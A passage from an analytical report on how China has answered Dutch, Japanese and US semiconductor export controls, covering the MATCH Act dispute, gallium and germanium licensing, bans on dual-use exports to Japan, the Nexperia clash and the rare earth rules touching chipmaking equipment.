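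When senators prepared to add the bill to the defence bill in July, the objection came from the Chinese embassy in Washington rather than the ministry. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesperson, demanded that Washington stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Wang Wentao met the new Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, in Beijing on 7 July, where they chaired the 18th meeting of the two countries' joint trade committee. Asked about Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands over which the two governments had clashed, MOFCOM said the ministers had agreed that governments should encourage companies to settle disputes through consultation and should keep chip supply chains secure and stable. *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access* (Li, 2026) reports that Wang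 also asked for a "fair, impartial and predictable" environment for Chinese investors, and that Sjoerdsma spoke of a "clean break" from earlier friction.

The ministry's account does not mention lithography, the main subject in March 2024. NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026) lists ASML among the disagreements that Sjoerdsma wanted to end, so the ministers may well have discussed it. By then, the ministry had less reason to press the point in public. Only weeks earlier, Sjoerdsma had raised Dutch concerns about the MATCH Act in Washington with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

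### Dutch opposition to the bill

Dutch objections grew stronger in November as the bill's chances of passing improved. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). His priority was to get the bill out of the defence package, since being linked to it had made the bill much more likely to pass. The next day, ten lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

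Chinese state media have an obvious interest in a quarrel between the US and Dutch governments. In written answers to parliament in 2026, the Dutch government opposed the bill's extraterritorial effect on the ground that each country is responsible for its own export controls. It does not share China's objection to the controls themselves, and it has not offered to repeal the Dutch ones, which it extended in September 2024 and tightened again in January 2025.

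In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. It did so partly to persuade the US Congress that it was a dependable partner. At the time of the July visit to Beijing, Sjoerdsma called China's trade surplus with the EU a threat to Europe's future and raised the forced labour of Uyghurs.

The Netherlands has a commercial motive as well as concerns about sovereignty. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the bill (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Dutch and Chinese interests overlap here, since both governments want ASML to keep selling and servicing some machines in China. They disagree about which ones, and about whether the Netherlands should restrict the rest.

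The campaign widened in early December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns about the bill after a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

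But on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg. As of 7 December Congress had not voted but was due to later that month, and Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington for two days. "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," Darroch quoted him as saying.

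## Minerals and other exports as means of pressure

The ministry announced no countermeasure alongside these protests, but China has restricted several other exports since 2023, including minerals and finished chips. The first restrictions, on gallium and germanium, are the most likely to have been retaliation for the chip controls. China gave other reasons for the later ones, which are better evidence of how much pressure it can apply than of how it responds to lithography rules.

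### Gallium and germanium

On 3 July 2023 the ministry and China's customs administration announced that from 1 August exporters would need licences for eight gallium and six germanium products, according to Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023). The stated purpose was to safeguard national security and interests.

Manufacturers use gallium to make gallium arsenide and gallium nitride, which go into lasers, LEDs, telecommunications equipment and military radar. These compounds have no effective substitute in many defence uses, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Its companion summary, *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), lists fibre optics and infrared optics as the largest US uses of germanium, followed by semiconductors and solar cells.

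China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, mostly as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. Its share of germanium is less certain. Nurmamat (2024) put it at about 60 percent of output, while S&P Global's *Market Report* (2026) gives China more than 90 percent of refining capacity, which is a different measure. Tolcin warns that estimates of world production are difficult to verify, but either share would be large enough for China to cause a shortage.

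Under the new system, Chinese exporters had to apply for a licence, name the overseas customer and say how the customer would use the metal, according to Engineering News' *China allows a trickle of critical minerals exports ahead of graphite curbs*. Foreign buyers rushed to stock up in July, when germanium exports more than doubled from the previous month. In August, exports of both metals fell to zero, according to Mining Weekly's *China exported no germanium, gallium in Aug after export curbs*.

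The ministry announced on 21 September that it had approved some applications, according to Global Times' *Chinese Commerce Ministry approves exports of gallium, germanium in accordance with law* (2023). Gallium exports recovered from 0.25 tonnes in October to 7.3 tonnes in December, close to the 2022 monthly average of 7.9 tonnes, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s gallium export volume for December hit highest level since July*. The roughly two-month interruption may have been a deliberate delay, or just the time a new licensing office needed to process its first applications. Traders still found the process slow and its standards unclear in early 2024. One Chinese gallium trader thought approvals had tightened again after November, "including towards Japan and South Korea", according to Fastmarkets' *China’s gallium export control continues to squeeze market, despite higher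 December exports*.

Japan nevertheless continued to receive gallium. The consultancy Sinolytics found that direct Chinese exports to the United States fell to zero after August 2023, while exports to Japan, Germany and South Korea resumed under licence. Japan received 8,007 kilograms in the first two months of 2025 (Jennings and Nurmamat, 2026, *China cuts exports of 2 hi-tech metals to Japan*). That is about four tonnes a month, or half of China's average monthly exports worldwide in 2022.

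There is less evidence on the Netherlands. Russia, Belgium, Germany and Japan took 98 percent of China's germanium metal exports in 2025, by Tolcin's figures, so at most about 2 percent went directly to Dutch buyers. Dutch companies may buy little raw germanium, or buy it through Belgium or Germany, so the figures don't show that the ministry refused Dutch applications. They do suggest that withholding the metal would put little direct pressure on the Netherlands.

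### Were the licences retaliation?

The timing suggests a link to the Dutch and Japanese controls. The ministry announced the measure three days after the Dutch government published its lithography rules, and the licences took effect nine days after Japan's equipment list. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) that the measure "appears calculated to respond" to chip controls by the United States and its allies.

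Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, went further. Ma (2023) reported on 5 July, in *Former vice-minister of commerce*, that Wei had told the state-run China Daily that the licences were "just the beginning of China's countermeasures" and would cause panic in certain countries. Wei could not speak for the ministry, though he may have known what his former colleagues were thinking. He also said that China would escalate if high-tech restrictions became tougher. The article presents this as a warning to Washington, which was reportedly planning new limits on AI chips, and does not mention Japan or the Netherlands.

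The ministry denied it the next day. Its spokesperson Shu Jueting said that the controls did not target any specific country and were not a complete ban, and that exporters who met the rules would get permits. *China's export control measures not a complete ban* (Zhong, 2023) reports that she also said China had given the United States and the EU advance notice through its export control dialogues with them.

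Her denial that the licences were a countermeasure is weak evidence, because the ministry had good reason to deny it whether or not it was true. Other members questioned the licences at the World Trade Organization that same week, and calling them a countermeasure would have made them harder to defend there. The ministry also did not accept similar statements from Japan and the Netherlands, which say that their equipment rules target no country and are not bans.

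The prior notice is more useful because it suggests that China had decided on the licences before the announcement. The ministry could hardly have drafted a list of 14 items in three days, so the licences were probably not a reaction to the Dutch publication. They could still have been a response to the plans that the Dutch and Japanese governments had announced in March. The date of the notice would help settle this, but Shu apparently did not say when China gave it.

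Later decisions were more clearly aimed at the United States. In *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (2026), Brian Hart and Matthew Funaiole of CSIS found that China approved most licences at first, but that in December 2024 the ministry banned gallium exports to the United States by name. The ban also covered germanium, antimony and superhard materials. China suspended the ban on all these materials in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

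American customs data recorded some gallium imports from China until March 2025, well after Chinese data had shown no exports to the United States. Even so, China licensed exports to Japan and banned them to the United States. China's 2023 controls were probably a response to the chip controls as a whole, aimed mainly at Washington, and were at most a warning to Tokyo and The Hague.

### The threats of September 2024

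Leonard and colleagues reported for Bloomberg on 2 September 2024 that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan in private with severe economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment to Chinese firms. The report cited unnamed sources and did not identify the officials' ministry.

According to the same sources, Toyota had privately told officials in Tokyo that China could react to new controls by cutting off minerals essential for making cars. Bloomberg did not report that any Chinese official had threatened this. Japanese and American officials took the risk seriously enough to work on a strategy for securing supplies, especially after China's 2023 restrictions. Toyota's opinion also mattered in Tokyo because the company had invested in a new chip campus in southern Japan.

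China had restricted mineral exports to Japan before. In 2010 it temporarily suspended shipments of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, after a clash in disputed waters of the East China Sea. The dispute was over territory rather than chips, but the suspension alarmed Japan's electronics industry and led Japanese companies to build stockpiles.

Japan extended its equipment controls in April 2025, and in the same month China began to require export licences for several heavy rare earths and magnets that contain them. China was then in a tariff war with the United States, and was more likely responding to that than carrying out its threat of 2024, since the licences applied to exports to all countries.

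### The bans on dual-use exports to Japan

Japan eventually lost much of its supply of several Chinese minerals because of a dispute over Taiwan, not its controls on chipmaking equipment. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival and justify a military response. On 6 January 2026 the ministry, citing her remarks, banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military uses, and to anyone else who could use them to strengthen Japan's armed forces (MOFCOM, 2026). It also threatened legal action against people in other countries who passed such items of Chinese origin on to Japan. The ban therefore applies extraterritorially, like the US rules that China objects to.

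The ministry then targeted named companies and institutions. On 24 February it barred Chinese exporters from supplying dual-use items to 20 Japanese entities, including Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding company, and put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list. Exporters can still apply to supply a company on the watch list, but they must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the items will not help Japan's military. The ministry's usual deadline for a decision does not apply to these applications, so they can wait indefinitely. MOFCOM (2026) said the aim was to curb Japan's "remilitarization" and its pursuit of nuclear weapons. On 29 June the ministry added 20 entities to each list, citing Japan's deployment of offensive weapons and its missile launches overseas.

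The ministry says these measures affect only a small number of entities and do not affect normal trade, but Chinese customs data are hard to reconcile with that claim.

| Chinese exports to Japan | Period | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | January–February | 8,007 kg | 0 |
| Germanium | January–February | 400 kg | 0 |
| Yttrium oxide | January–September | 887 tonnes | 18 tonnes |
| Rare earth magnets | August | about 256 tonnes | about 212 tonnes |

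The gallium and germanium figures come from Jennings and Nurmamat, and the magnet figures from China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). The yttrium figures come from 凤凰网's *中国氧化钇1至9月对日出口降至18吨，较去年同期887吨骤减约98%* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Japan's Kyodo agency and calls yttrium indispensable for chipmaking equipment. Yttrium oxide exports to Japan fell by about 98 percent, far more than one would expect from a measure confined to military suppliers. However, Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* describes the stalled items as mainly related to defence, which fits the ministry's stated aim better.

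China evidently could stop these exports without a published rule. The first ban came in January, but shipments of gallium, dysprosium and terbium to Japan had already stopped in December, according to Reuters' *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat* (2026). When Jennings and Nurmamat wrote, Chinese officials had not publicly acknowledged any specific curb on gallium or germanium for Japan. China can also resume supply briefly and stop again. It sent Japan 6,000 kilograms of gallium in May, according to Asian Metal's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after four-month hiatus* (2026), and none in June, as Cefai (2026) reported for Reuters.

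China also applied the pressure selectively. As of May, it was still exporting normal quantities of finished magnets, which carmakers need, but withholding the metals that Japanese magnet makers need. Shin-Etsu, one of the largest of those magnet makers, had stopped taking new orders for magnets containing dysprosium, according to one of its customers. So something close to what Toyota feared happened, though for a different reason and at first with less harm to the car industry. Magnet shipments fell later, and in July they were 52 percent lower than a year earlier.

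Japan has stockpiles and is funding new suppliers, but replacing China will take years. The Australian company Lynas produced eight tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in the first quarter of 2026. China exported about 14 tonnes of the two metals to Japan each month in 2024, so Lynas's entire output would cover roughly a fifth of those shipments.

These measures have not changed Japan's position on Taiwan, as Takaichi confirmed at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. She had no one-on-one talks with Xi Jinping there, according to Reuters' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). A month earlier, the Chinese Foreign Ministry had repeated that China's export controls on Japan were meant to prevent remilitarization, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

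The shipments stopped within weeks of Takaichi's remarks and more than six months after Japan's latest equipment controls took effect. These dates make it less likely that the equipment controls were an unstated motive, but they don't rule it out.

### Nexperia

In 2025 China and the Netherlands clashed over control of Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). On 30 September the Dutch government intervened in the company under its Goods Availability Act, and an Amsterdam court then took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech. In October China halted exports of chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations.

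Nexperia's Dutch headquarters made the shortage worse on 26 October by announcing that it would stop sending wafers to the Chinese plant. On 1 November the Chinese government announced exemptions for eligible exports, which MOFCOM later described as covering compliant shipments for civilian use. By then carmakers, including some with factories in China, were running short of chips. In its account of the dispute, MOFCOM blamed the Dutch order and the wafer halt for the disruption and did not mention lithography.

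Chinese and Dutch officials met in Beijing on 18 and 19 November, and the Dutch offered to suspend the order. MOFCOM welcomed this as "a first step" but demanded that they withdraw it completely. This is the clearest case of a Dutch concession after Chinese pressure. However, China had eased its halt more than two weeks earlier, so it did not simply withhold chips until the Dutch gave in. Both governments were also worried about carmakers.

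The court ruling remained in force, and by September 2026 Wingtech had still not regained control of Nexperia. By then a Chinese court had frozen assets worth 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch chip equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). The freeze was part of Wingtech's effort to recover Nexperia, not retaliation for equipment controls.

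The Nexperia case matters to the lithography dispute because it shows that China can quickly hurt Dutch and other European industry by restricting exports of ordinary goods. But the restrictions also affected factories in China, and the Dutch side could retaliate by withholding wafers. That response would probably work less well a second time, because Nexperia's Chinese business has since looked for other wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant.

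### Rare earths in chipmaking equipment

One set of Chinese rules would have applied directly to chipmaking machines. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, issued on 9 October 2025, required foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain foreign-made magnets, magnet-containing parts and sputtering targets (the material some deposition machines use to make thin films). The requirement applied if listed rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A German supplier might therefore have needed a Chinese permit to sell a motor to ASML.

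The notice singled out advanced chipmaking. The ministry would decide case by case on items for making or testing logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, or memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on items for the equipment and materials used to produce them. A model declaration attached to the notice extended the 0.1 percent test to finished products that contain controlled parts. An entire lithography machine might have fallen below that threshold, since one priced at $200 million would be covered only if it contained $200,000 worth of the listed Chinese rare earths. The rule was therefore more likely to affect the supply of parts than the sale of the machine.

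China's rare earth rules closely resemble American practice. They cover foreign goods that contain a small share of Chinese material, and they use a threshold near 14 nanometres. The ministry gave military uses of rare earths and non-proliferation as its reasons. When the United States threatened 100 percent tariffs in response, the ministry accused it of a "double standard" and cited American controls on semiconductor equipment. The ministry was defending its rules, but its reply comes close to admitting that they were connected to those controls. Reuters' *China Adds Controls on Rare Earths, Magnet Technology* (2025) suggested that American efforts to tighten equipment controls may have prompted the Chinese rules. The ministry did not include any Dutch or Japanese measure in its list of grievances.

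China suspended the October rules for a year in November 2025, after Xi met President Trump in South Korea. The suspension came before the permit requirement for foreign-made goods could take effect on 1 December. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirement for rare earths is still in force. Whether suppliers to ASML and Tokyo Electron will need Chinese permits after 10 January depends mostly on trade talks between China and the United States.
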